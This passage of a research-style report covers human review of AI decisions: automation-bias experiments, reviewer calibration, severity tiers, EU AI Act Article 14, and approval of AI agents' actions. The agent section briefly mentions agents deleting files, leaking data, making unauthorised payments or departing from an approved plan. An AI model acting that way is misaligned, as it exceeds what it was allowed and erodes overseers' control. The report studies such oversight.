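A lender with a dozen loan officers can't fill all these roles. At a minimum, the person who keeps the answers shouldn't manage the officers or take the test. Several small lenders could share a set of anonymised cases and pay an outside body to run the test, much as PERFORMS does for breast screening centres. Each would get more cases and a fairer comparison than it could manage alone. But lenders use different AI systems and lending criteria, so a shared set would work better for errors such as forged accounts than for borderline applications.

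## What to change when reviewers are poorly calibrated

Attempts to improve how people rely on AI have a mixed record. Among the experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the intervention helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. An organisation is more likely to succeed if it first works out what is causing the problem. More training won't do much for a reviewer who spots errors but is afraid to override the AI, and a reminder to be vigilant won't help one who can't see the relevant documents.

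Test scores can narrow down the cause:

| Pattern of scores | Likely cause | What to try first |
|---|---|---|
| Low d′ across the team | Reviewers lack the information that would reveal an error | Extra evidence, or explanations they can check |
| Low d′ for one reviewer, on cases that colleagues get right | Missing skill | Training on the kinds of error that reviewer missed |
| d′ drops at busy times | Too little time | Fewer cases per reviewer |
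| Normal d′, too few overrides | Too much faith in the AI, or a penalty for overriding | The AI's real error rate for each type of case, and no penalty |
| Normal d′, too many overrides | Too little faith in the AI, or blame only for missed errors | The same error rates, and scores that count false overrides |
| More accurate alone than with the AI | The AI's answer sways the reviewer | Evidence in place of a recommendation, or possibly judgment-first review |
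| Good decisions, poorly calibrated confidence | No feedback | A personal calibration table |

The causes in the table are only likely ones, so someone should also talk to the reviewers and watch them work before spending money on a remedy.

If a reviewer has two problems, signal detection theory can help decide which to tackle first. Suppose an AI is wrong in 5 percent of cases, and each false override does 1 unit of harm while each miss does 10. A reviewer has a d′ of 1.5 and a criterion of 1.2, when the best criterion would be 0.43. The table gives the total harm from 1,000 cases.

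| Change | Catch rate | False override rate | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review at all | 0% | 0% | 500 |
| Reviewer as tested | 33% | 2.6% | 361 |
| Best threshold, same d′ | 63% | 12% | 300 |
| d′ raised to 2.0, same threshold | 42% | 1.4% | 303 |
| Both | 75% | 9% | 213 |

Moving the threshold does as much good here as a large improvement in skill, and it is probably cheaper.

### Low sensitivity: missing information

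Explaining the AI's answer can give reviewers information they lack, but it can also make them more willing to accept wrong answers. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem from scratch.

Three experiments in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026) show how much the task matters. In the first, 27 master's students worked on up to 16 visual puzzles, each a pattern with a missing panel. They answered alone, then saw the AI's answer, and finally saw an explanation, either in words or as a heatmap of the parts of the image that had influenced the AI. Seeing the AI's answer raised their accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 percent. After the explanation, accuracy was 48.8 percent, but average confidence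 had risen from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale.

In the second experiment, 100 students each attempted ten visual puzzles, four of which the AI got wrong. Students without AI got 24.6 percent right, and the four groups with AI got between 53.5 and 60.5 percent. Adding a written explanation, a heatmap or the AI's probabilities made no significant difference. Students who saw written explanations corrected 16.2 percent of the AI's errors, compared with 37.5 percent for those who saw probabilities, although this difference could be due to chance.

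In the third experiment, 80 students answered ten verbal logic questions from the law school admission test. The AI was again wrong on four of the ten, but this time explanations helped a great deal:

| What students saw | Accepted the AI's right answers | Corrected its wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Answer and AI-written explanation | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |
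| Answer and expert-written explanation | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
| Answer and AI's probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |

Only the group with AI-written explanations did better than the AI alone, which was right 60 percent of the time. That group still missed more than half of the AI's errors.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that a written explanation suits a verbal problem because the reader can compare the two directly, whereas with a visual puzzle the reader has to translate words into shapes. That fits the finding about the effort of checking. But the experiments also used different AI models, and the one in the verbal task often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers, so the type of task may not fully explain the difference in results. Each group also had only 20 students.

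For a lender, this suggests giving officers reasons they can check against the file, such as "turnover fell by a third last year". That would also fit the field experiment by Wang, Zhang and Lu, in which loan evaluators disagreed with the algorithm more selectively after seeing its reasons.

Another idea is to give only part of an explanation, so that people have to think. In *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025), de Jong and colleagues tested this on 264 people looking for the shortest route through a network and 210 people correcting spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more.

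### Low sensitivity: missing skill

More skilled reviewers are harder to mislead, but they can still be misled. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. They rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The suggestions were right for the first ten mammograms and wrong for 12 of the other 40.

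| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestions were right, so a hospital with a reliable AI might not notice which of its radiologists were vulnerable to wrong ones. The figures don't show how many of the mistakes the suggestions caused, because they don't compare the same mammograms with and without AI.

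*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar pattern among nine readers of brain scans, apparently only three per experience group. When the AI marked an aneurysm that wasn't there, inexperienced readers rated 7 of 30 readings as unremarkable, compared with 19 of 30 without the AI. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both with and without the AI.

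A training course may not be able to replace years of experience. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan in which all the physicians had been trained in AI. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?*, both groups could consult ChatGPT-4o on six written cases, but one group received advice containing deliberate errors on three of them. The newsletter AI-Rx reports that this group's diagnostic accuracy was 73.3 percent, compared with 84.9 percent for the other group.

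The trial shows that trained physicians can still be misled, but it had no untrained group for comparison, so it doesn't show that training is useless. For a reviewer with low sensitivity, practice on the mistakes of the particular system seems more promising than general lessons about AI, though the evidence for this is mostly indirect. A loan officer who has seen ten forged invoices that the model accepted, for example, knows what to look for in the next one. The practice cases should include errors from the start. The radiologists in the mammography experiment began with ten correct suggestions, which may have taught them to trust the system.

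### Low sensitivity: too little time

Time pressure can make the AI's mistakes more damaging without making people accept them more often. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, at least two weeks later, with AI. In both rounds, they had a time limit on half of the images. The limit didn't change how often wrong advice led them to abandon a good estimate, but when they did abandon one, their final answers were further from the truth if they were under time pressure. They also gave the AI's estimate more weight when short of time.

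The paper notes that earlier studies have conflicting findings on whether time pressure makes people rely on automation more or less. An organisation can check this in its own data by comparing d′ at busy and quiet times. If d′ drops when reviewers are busy, reducing their caseload is a better first step than a course on automation bias. Loan officers at the Zhejiang lender similarly added less value when they were busy.

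Rotating reviewers between jobs might counter boredom and habituation. The strongest reason to rotate them in the research described so far is the rise in approvals among reviewers of AI-written code, but better code could also explain that rise. Reviewers who move to a new job also lose the advantage of experience. Alternating tasks within a day would give them a break without that loss.

### A misplaced threshold

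Reviewers who can spot errors but override too rarely may believe the AI is more accurate than it is. The organisation can tell them how often the AI is wrong, preferably by type of case. An overall error rate of 5 percent is little help if the AI is wrong on 2 percent of shop loans and 20 percent of farm loans.

Reviewers may also have good reasons not to override recommendations they disagree with. If every override requires a report and an acceptance requires nothing, a tired reviewer will accept. Requiring a short reason for a random sample of overrides and acceptances instead would remove that difference. Where managers discourage overrides, as some did in the Polish job centres, the organisation has to change how it judges the managers.

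Rewards probably have a limited effect, because in the experiment that Locke and Robinson reanalysed, people moved their thresholds much less than the payments justified. A more reliable approach may be for reviewers to estimate the chance of error and for the system to apply the threshold, but only if those estimates are reasonably good.

### Showing the AI's confidence

A reviewer's threshold can also be right on average but wrong for particular cases, because some of the AI's answers are much safer than others. Showing reviewers the AI's confidence is supposed to help with this.

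In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve 20 logic puzzles with five possible answers each. Participants answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer, labelled high, medium or low confidence, and could change their own. The AI was right on ten of the 20 puzzles. In a pilot study, people working without it got about 26 percent right.

The label was helpful on eight puzzles, where the AI was right with high confidence or wrong with low confidence. It was misleading on seven puzzles and "medium" on the other five. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with helpful labels and by only 2 points on the puzzles with misleading labels.

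The researchers measured two kinds of mistake, using the odds ratios of Cabitza and colleagues. The automation bias score, for giving in to wrong advice, was 0.46 for advice labelled high-confidence and 0.14 for advice labelled low-confidence. The conservatism score, for failing to take right advice, was about 0.5 for high-confidence advice and about 6 for low-confidence advice, so people who started with a wrong answer usually did not take right advice when it was labelled low-confidence.

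Participants also rated high-confidence answers as more useful than low-confidence ones (2.48 against 1.87 on a four-point scale). Whether the label was helpful affected the ratings much less (2.21 against 2.09).

The 20-point gain is probably far more than a real system could deliver. If an AI is always right when its confidence is high and always wrong when it is low, its confidence identifies every mistake, which is much more than calibration requires. Across all 15 puzzles with a high or low label, the label correctly indicated whether the AI was right only eight times, barely better than chance, yet people were still guided by it. The helpful and misleading labels also appeared on different puzzles, in a fixed order, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles themselves.

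An organisation should make a calibration table for the AI before showing anyone the AI's confidence labels. If the answers marked "high" aren't clearly more accurate than those marked "low", reviewers will be better off without the labels.

### When reviewers do better without the AI

Some reviewers judge well on their own but worse after seeing the AI's answer. A recent experiment with doctors casts doubt on the apparent remedy, judgment-first review, in which reviewers commit to an answer before they see the AI's.

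Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, studied 48 people whom they call physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students, 19 were resident physicians and 11 were more experienced. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with help from an AI that the researchers said was 96 percent accurate. The recordings, half of them abnormal, came in four blocks of ten. The AI was right on 90 percent of the first block, 60 percent of the second, 50 percent of the third and none of the fourth. In the fourth block, the sound wave shown on screen also came from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

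The researchers randomly assigned half the participants to see the AI's answer before listening. The other half listened, gave an answer and their confidence in it, then saw the AI's answer and could revise their own.

Accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI alone. In the other three, they did better than the AI but worse than the judgment-first group had done before seeing the AI's answers. That group's unaided accuracy didn't change significantly over the four blocks, so the later recordings weren't noticeably harder, and the AI was making people less accurate.

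Judgment-first review didn't help. In the last block, people who committed to an answer first were right 52 percent of the time, and those who saw the AI's answer first were right 65 percent of the time. These figures are also the catch rates, because the AI was always wrong in that block and there were only two possible answers. The evidence that judgment-first review did harm is weak. The 95 percent interval for the difference, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from 27 points worse to 2 points better, which leaves little room for a benefit.

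Only six of the 48 participants volunteered afterwards that the system had got worse, and 18 said so when the researchers asked directly about changes. Average trust in the system fell slightly, from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale. In the judgment-first group, people's confidence in their unaided answers started to fall before their trust in the AI did, even though those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy of 96 percent led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

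The experiment compressed a breakdown into 40 recordings, always in the same order, and participants had no patient to examine. A real fault could be subtler or more erratic. The last block also combined wrong answers with mismatched pictures, so nobody can separate their effects.

### Why judgment-first review helped elsewhere

Earlier research was more encouraging. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos analysed the answers of 199 people recruited online, who looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI, right 75 percent of the time, suggested both. Some participants saw its suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs meant to make them think first: they answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or had to click a button to see it.

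| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Designs that made people think first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

The three designs more than tripled accuracy on questions where the AI was wrong, with no significant differences between them. But people without AI still did much better on those questions, and overall accuracy rose by only 1 point. A 19-point gain on a quarter of the questions would alone have raised overall accuracy by almost 5 points, so people must have lost about 5 points on the questions where the AI was right.

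Of the several differences between the two experiments that could explain the results, the most important may be how easy the errors were to see. The meal AI failed to recognise an ingredient in the photograph, which anyone who looked properly could notice, and judgment-first review makes people look. A faint heart murmur is much harder to be sure about even after careful attention, so a physician who had committed to an answer could still be persuaded to change it.

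The physicians had also heard that the AI was 96 percent accurate. Because they committed to an answer first, they saw every time they disagreed with it, which may have lowered their confidence. People in the meal experiment had much more room to improve because they started from 8 percent. The heart-sound experiment had 24 people per group, so chance could also explain part of the contrast.

Other studies don't settle the matter. *AI Watchdog* cites an experiment with 373 participants on psychiatric decisions about the risk of violence. In it, three methods of making people think harder all failed to reduce the AI's biasing influence, particularly among people who don't enjoy thinking hard. *Who Does What?*, a review of the roles people give to language models, notes that such methods worsened automation bias in some studies.

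Judgment-first review is still worth considering for the records it produces. Suppose physicians are right 80 percent of the time on their own. They will disagree with an AI that is 96 percent accurate on about 2 of every 10 recordings, and on about 4 if its accuracy drops to 60 percent. One physician can't reliably detect that drop from ten recordings, since about one in six would see four or more disagreements even if the AI were still 96 percent accurate. But if a hospital pools 240 recordings from 24 physicians, it should expect about 54 disagreements at 96 percent accuracy and about 106 at 60 percent. If the AI were still 96 percent accurate, chance would rarely produce more than 70. Schlicker and colleagues also suggest that hospitals and developers may be better placed than individual physicians to detect malfunctions.

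### Changing what the AI shows

The AI could also present information without recommending a decision. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes a 2022 experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts read about men in mental health crises and chose between sending medical help and calling the police. The researchers randomly varied the men's race and religion. A biased AI influenced people's choices when it recommended what to do, but their choices stayed unbiased when the AI only flagged a risk of violence.

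Softening a recommendation may not be enough. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), an AI listed some treatment plans as "options to consider". Clinicians who saw the list chose one of those plans 38.5 percent of the time, compared with 15.6 percent for clinicians without AI. The list increased the choice of good plans from 29.7 to 57.2 percent and of poor plans from 1.8 to 17.8 percent, and the sizes of these increases did not differ significantly. A list of "options to avoid" had less influence overall, but when it wrongly included a good plan, the share of clinicians choosing that plan fell from 15.5 to 4.1 percent.

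A lender could try this by showing officers that an applicant's turnover fell and two invoices don't match, without showing the recommendation to refuse. The lender would lose some of the benefit of correct recommendations, so it should measure both kinds of error before and after the change.

### Poorly calibrated confidence

Reviewers who never learn how their decisions turned out are unlikely to know how often they are right. After each round of testing, the organisation can give each reviewer their own calibration table and show them which cases they got wrong and why. Errors should be about as common in the feedback cases as in ordinary work, because users of the image-labelling app in Epping and colleagues' study appeared to set their thresholds based on the cases on which they got feedback.

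As the blood-cell experiment and the one by Ma and colleagues suggest, better calibration may not make reviewers any better at catching errors.

The organisation can also correct a reviewer's reported confidence without changing the reviewer. If someone who reports 90 percent confidence is right 75 percent of the time, the system can treat that person's 90 as 75. This needs enough test cases at each level of confidence, and it fails if the reviewer's habits change. It also can't help with a reviewer who reports 90 percent for everything, because right and wrong decisions would get the same correction.

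### Checking whether a remedy worked

Reviewers with the worst scores tend to improve on the next test even if nobody does anything. The reviewer in an earlier example caught 10 of 20 errors, but their true catch rate was probably nearer 64 percent, so we would expect them to score 14 points higher on a second test. A manager who had sent the reviewer on a course between the tests would probably credit the course for the improvement.

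To avoid this mistake, the organisation can give the remedy first to a randomly chosen half of the low scorers and compare them with the other half. It should compare false overrides as well as catches. In a small team, the comparison will be precise enough to detect only a very large effect, so it makes sense to start with cheap remedies that are unlikely to do harm, such as fixing the screen.

The same caution applies to moving someone to other work. A reviewer who does badly on a reliable test, and still does badly after training and a lighter workload, may be better suited to another job. If the low scores come from one type of case, sending those cases to a colleague may be enough.

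### When to redesign or remove the reviewer's role

Review reduces harm only if the errors it catches matter more than the correct recommendations it spoils. In terms of the earlier formula for β, this means that

$$\frac{\text{catch rate}}{\text{false override rate}} > \frac{\Pr(\text{right})}{\Pr(\text{wrong})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false override}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

Suppose the AI is wrong in 1 percent of cases and a miss is ten times as harmful as a false override. The right-hand side is then 9.9. A reviewer who catches 63 percent of errors and overrides 12 percent of correct recommendations has a ratio of only about 5, so the AI would do better alone. With the best possible threshold, the same person would catch 22 percent of errors and override 1.1 percent of correct recommendations. In 1,000 cases, that would prevent harm equivalent to about 11 false overrides, or roughly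 one miss. If each review takes half an hour, those 1,000 reviews would take 500 hours.

Remedies are unlikely to make human review worthwhile if reviewers have no information that the AI lacks, if checking an answer takes as long as working it out, or if the team still falls short of the required ratio after the organisation has fixed the screen, the workload and the incentives. Even a skilled reviewer is wasting time if nobody acts on their overrides.

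The evidence that people can hold back a good AI is strongest for written tests. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a randomised trial in which physicians scored 76 percent on diagnostic reasoning with access to GPT-4 and 74 percent without it, while the model alone scored 92 percent. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* gives the critics' explanation that doctors often reject correct suggestions in favour of their first impressions. But written cases already include the facts that a doctor would normally have to get from the patient, so the model alone might do much worse in a clinic.

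Changing the reviewer's role can work better than abolishing it. *Augmentation or erosion?* also covers a Swedish trial in which 105,934 women had either standard breast screening, with two radiologists reading every mammogram, or AI-supported screening. AI-supported screening detected 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for standard screening, and reduced the reading workload by 44 percent. Cancers diagnosed between screening rounds were no more common in the AI-supported group. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer.

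Cohen and colleagues used existing answers to their visual puzzles to test a different division of labour, taking the AI's answer when its probabilities clearly favoured one option and the person's answer otherwise. This would have got 69.5 percent right, compared with 60.5 percent for the people who saw the probabilities and made every decision themselves. Nobody has shown that it would work as well on new answers.

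Some systems already work without a reviewer for each case. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a test of an autonomous system that screens people with diabetes for eye disease. Among 900 people, it detected 87.2 percent of cases and cleared 90.7 percent of those without the disease, with no specialist checking its results at the clinic. Price's proposal, described in The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026), would have people check the system instead of each decision. Developers and regulators would test medical AI with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts would audit random samples once it is in use.

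An organisation may not be free to do this. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs before anyone acts on them, according to BMJ (2026). Where the law requires a reviewer, the organisation can still change what the reviewer sees, how many cases they handle and what happens when they object.

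Sometimes the best change is to remove the AI. Once the heart-sound system's accuracy had dropped to 60 percent, the physicians would have done better without it, and switching it off would have helped them more than any training course or new screen.

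## Oversight set by the severity of consequences

All the remedies in the previous section start from test results. An organisation that has no results yet, or whose decisions are too rare to test, can still decide how much human review each decision gets based on how much harm a mistake would do.

### Sorting decisions into severity tiers

The organisation first lists the decisions that its AI makes or recommends. It then rates each decision by how much harm an error would cause, how hard that harm would be to undo, how many people the error would affect and how far it would interfere with their rights. These ratings determine the decision's severity tier, and each tier has its own review requirements.

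A lender might rate five of its decisions like this, from 0 (negligible) to 4 (extreme):

| Decision | Size of harm | Hard to undo | People affected | Rights affected | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| When to send a payment reminder | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Charging a €20 late fee | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Refusing a small-business loan | 2 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Freezing a company's accounts over suspected fraud | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
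| Repossessing a family's home | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 |

The tier here is the highest of the four ratings, because an average would be misleading. The repossession's ratings average 3.25, which would round down to tier 3 only because a mistaken repossession harms a single family.

The lender could then attach these duties:

| Tier | Review duty |
|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | Someone checks a random sample after the decisions take effect |
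| 2 | One reviewer accepts or overrides each recommendation before it takes effect |
| 3 | Two reviewers decide separately, and the decision goes ahead only if both agree |
| 4 | No automation: a person decides without a recommendation from the AI |

Severity ratings should describe the consequences of a possible error, not the recommendation itself. In Spain's VioGén system, for example, even a low risk rating needs careful review, because a woman could die if the rating is too low.

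A lender can also lower a decision's tier by making errors easier to undo. If freezes left wages and rent payments untouched for the first week, a mistaken freeze would do much less damage, and one reviewer might be enough.

### The EU AI Act's high-risk class

The AI Act sorts AI systems in a similar way. It bans some practices, sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems, requires transparency from some others and leaves the rest unregulated, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026).

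A system can be high-risk because it is part of a product, such as a medical device, that needs an outside safety assessment under EU law, or because it is used in one of the fields listed in the Act's Annex III. According to the National Law Review, these fields include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* also mentions biometrics, migration and access to essential services.

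The Act therefore mostly rates whole fields, whereas the lender above rated individual decisions. It makes an exception for systems in a listed field that pose no significant risk. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, confirms that the company supplying such a system assesses the risk itself. The company must document its reasoning before selling the system, and national authorities can ask to see the documentation.

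Article 14 of the Act requires human oversight measures for high-risk systems to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", as Langer and colleagues quote it. The supplier can build these measures into the system, specify measures for the customer to carry out, or do both. According to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 14*, overseers must be able to monitor the system, interpret its outputs and override it.

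The Act defines a risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, according to the annotated text in Springlex's *Article 14 Human oversight*. A supplier that follows this definition has to estimate how often errors will cause harm as well as how bad the harm would be. Article 14 doesn't give a formula for turning those estimates into a number of reviewers.

The EU AI Act sets a minimum number of human reviewers only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on a camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The reason given in Recital 73, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is the "significant consequences" of an incorrect match. The two people can come from different organisations,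 and one can be the person operating the system.

Suppose each checker rejects 70 percent of wrong matches and 5 percent of right ones. If their judgements are independent, both will confirm a wrong match 0.3 × 0.3 = 9 percent of the time, compared with 30 percent for one checker. But at least one of them will reject a right match about 10 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for one checker. In practice a second checker will help less than this, because two people looking at the same blurred image tend to make the same mistakes.

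According to *Article 14 human oversight*, the rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This exception is hard to justify by the severity of the consequences, since a wrong match in those fields can lead to an arrest or a deportation.

### Which duties apply now

As of December 2026, nobody has to comply with Article 14 yet. It would have applied from August 2026, but the European Union postponed it in July.

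| Rule | What it covers | What it requires | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person | No decisions by automation alone, with several exceptions | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 4 | Anyone who supplies or uses an AI system | Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | Already applies |
| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems in the Annex III fields, such as credit and employment | Oversight commensurate with the risks, and two separate checks for remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 |
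| AI Act, Article 14 | High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | Oversight commensurate with the risks | 2 August 2028 |

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is the closest thing to a severity tier already in force. Article 4 of the AI Act is much weaker. Since July 2026, it has stated explicitly that organisations don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level of understanding.

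The EU gave the lack of technical standards as one reason for the delay. According to European Parliament Research, the European standards bodies had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems by October 2026, the one on quality management.

Some systems may be exempt from Article 14 for much longer. If a supplier puts a type and model of system on the EU market before the relevant date, the high-risk rules will apply to it only once its design changes significantly. A private lender that installs a credit-scoring system in early 2027 could therefore use it for years without any duty under Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their design hasn't changed. For regulated products, the Commission can also limit the Act's requirements, including Article 14, where existing product law gives equivalent protection.

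### Canada's impact levels

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making applies to federal agencies. It sorts automated decisions into four levels by their likely impact, taking into account how long the effects last and whether they are reversible. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, by Ben Green of the University of Michigan, quotes the 2021 version. For decisions with a "high" or "very high" impact, that version required specific points at which a person could intervene, and "the final decision must be made by a human". (Agencies should check the current version before relying on this wording.)

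The Canadian rule is more specific than Article 14 about who decides. If an AI assessed claims for disability benefits and an error would have a high impact, the Canadian rule would require an official to make the final decision on every claim. Article 14 requires only that people can effectively oversee the system, so an official who monitored it and stepped in when necessary might be enough. Neither rule sets a minimum share of errors that the official has to catch.

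### Approving the actions of AI agents

An AI agent carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a database. Someone supervising an agent may have to judge hundreds of small actions in a day, whereas a loan officer reviews one recommendation per applicant. Most of the agent's actions are harmless, but some can do serious damage. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) gives deleted files, leaked private data and unauthorised payments as examples.

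Companies that provide agents have started to sort these actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two levels of approval in Amazon's Bedrock Agents. The user only has to confirm straightforward actions, but for others the agent hands control back so that the user can change the details or add information first. Other measures on agent platforms include flagging irreversible actions and letting people review a plan before the agent starts.

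Reversibility matters especially for agents because it determines when a review can happen. A developer can let an agent edit code all afternoon and inspect the changes at the end, since version-control software can restore the old code. If an agent is going to delete a database that has no backup, the review has to happen beforehand, because the data can't be restored.

The measures that Mitchell and colleagues recommend fit the lender's first four tiers quite well. A list of permitted actions lets the agent do routine work without asking. The agent can submit a batch of related changes for review together. It has to stop for explicit approval before a consequential step, preferably giving the person several options. A second person also checks the most consequential actions. Mitchell and colleagues assembled these measures from earlier research and didn't test how well they work together.

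Developers already adjust their oversight to the consequences informally. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers who used coding agents at least once a week. One kept a "deny list" of things the agent must never delete. Another was happy to let the agent "just run wild" when building a quick prototype for a demonstration. A third read and approved every line of code destined for a larger system, because colleagues would rely on knowing exactly how it worked.

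The interviews also show how review can weaken. The developers rarely watched their agents work. When they checked the results, many relied on shortcuts, such as reading the agent's plan and assuming the agent had followed it, or treating code as correct once it passed its tests. Several placed the most trust in the agent on subjects they knew little about. One developer released a feature in a programming language they had not known a month earlier, after reviewing every line and deciding that the lines "looked legit".

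Approving an agent's plan is a poor substitute for approving an irreversible action, because the agent may depart from the plan. The agent should have to request approval again immediately before a deletion or payment, and the request should show exactly what the agent is about to do.

Twelve of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. The interviews took place in July and August 2025. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks, which made live monitoring easier to skip. Dhanorkar and colleagues acknowledge that longer tasks need separate study.

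### Why start from consequences?

The main practical advantage is that an organisation can set tiers before it uses the AI. Measuring how many of the AI's errors reviewers catch requires examples of those errors, and a new system has not made any yet. An organisation can usually tell in advance that wrongly repossessing a home is worse than wrongly charging a late fee. It needs data only if it also wants to account for how likely each error is, as the AI Act does.

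Tiers can also cover errors that are too rare to measure. Suppose a lender's AI recommends freezing 2,000 companies' accounts a year, and one recommendation in 20,000 would bankrupt a healthy company. Such an error would occur about once every ten years, so collecting the 50 needed for even a rough catch rate would take about 500 years. The lender could test reviewers on invented examples, but catch rates from tests tend to be too high. Requiring two reviewers from the start seems a reasonable precaution, provided there is some reason to think they would notice the problem.

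Auditing is also simple, because an auditor can count the tier 3 decisions that lack a second reviewer's name. This checks only whether the organisation followed its procedure, which is the weakness of checklists discussed earlier.

There is also a moral argument, which doesn't depend on people being more accurate than the AI. Green criticises human oversight rules but explains why the idea appeals to so many lawmakers. An algorithm applies fixed rules and can't adapt to circumstances its designers didn't foresee, whereas people expect a decision about them to take account of their situation. Some studies have found that people find being evaluated by an algorithm dehumanising. A family facing repossession may reasonably want someone to hear their explanation even if the AI is right more often, though the review does nothing for them if the reviewer approves the repossession without reading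 the file. Severity tiers give priority to the people with the most to lose, whereas a policy based only on average accuracy could neglect them because they are few.

### When reviewers don't catch the errors

The most damaging criticism of severity tiers is that they assume a reviewer helps. Green surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that the evidence doesn't support this assumption.

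Twenty of the documents restrict fully automated decisions. Green objects that an agency can get around such a rule by adding a token reviewer. Fourteen of the documents stress that officials are free to disagree with the algorithm, but officials don't necessarily use that freedom well. Police in London, for example, believed facial recognition matches about three times as often as the system's accuracy justified, and judges in several parts of the United States often detained defendants despite recommendations to release them.

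The remaining seven documents require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely. They suggest that reviewers should understand the algorithm, consider all the relevant information and have the authority to disagree. Green argues that reviewers in serious cases usually have that authority already, that explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and that training reduces automation bias without eliminating it. Some guidance treats a decision as fully automated if the reviewer agrees with the algorithm too often, which gives someone reviewing an accurate system a reason to override correct recommendations.

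Green also objects that these rules make bad systems look safe and shift the blame to junior staff. After a facial recognition match led Detroit police to arrest the wrong man, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the companies behind the technology blamed how police had used it. Yet the chief also admitted that the system was wrong 96 percent of the time.

Two reviewers wouldn't have solved that problem. Of 100 matches from such a system, 96 would be wrong and 4 correct. The two checkers in the earlier example would both confirm about 9 of the wrong matches and 3 or 4 of the correct ones, so about 70 percent of the confirmed matches would still be wrong. Green concludes that no form of human oversight could have made this system acceptable.

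In *State v. Loomis*, the Wisconsin Supreme Court also relied on human oversight without giving it a coherent purpose. It allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a tool that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, but not to let it determine a sentence. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. As Green points out, the score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so there is no reason to use it if it can't change any.

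Green proposes institutional oversight instead. Before using an algorithm in high-stakes decisions, an agency would have to justify doing so in writing and provide evidence that the planned human review works. The agency could go ahead only after the public had been able to examine the justification and a democratic process had approved it.

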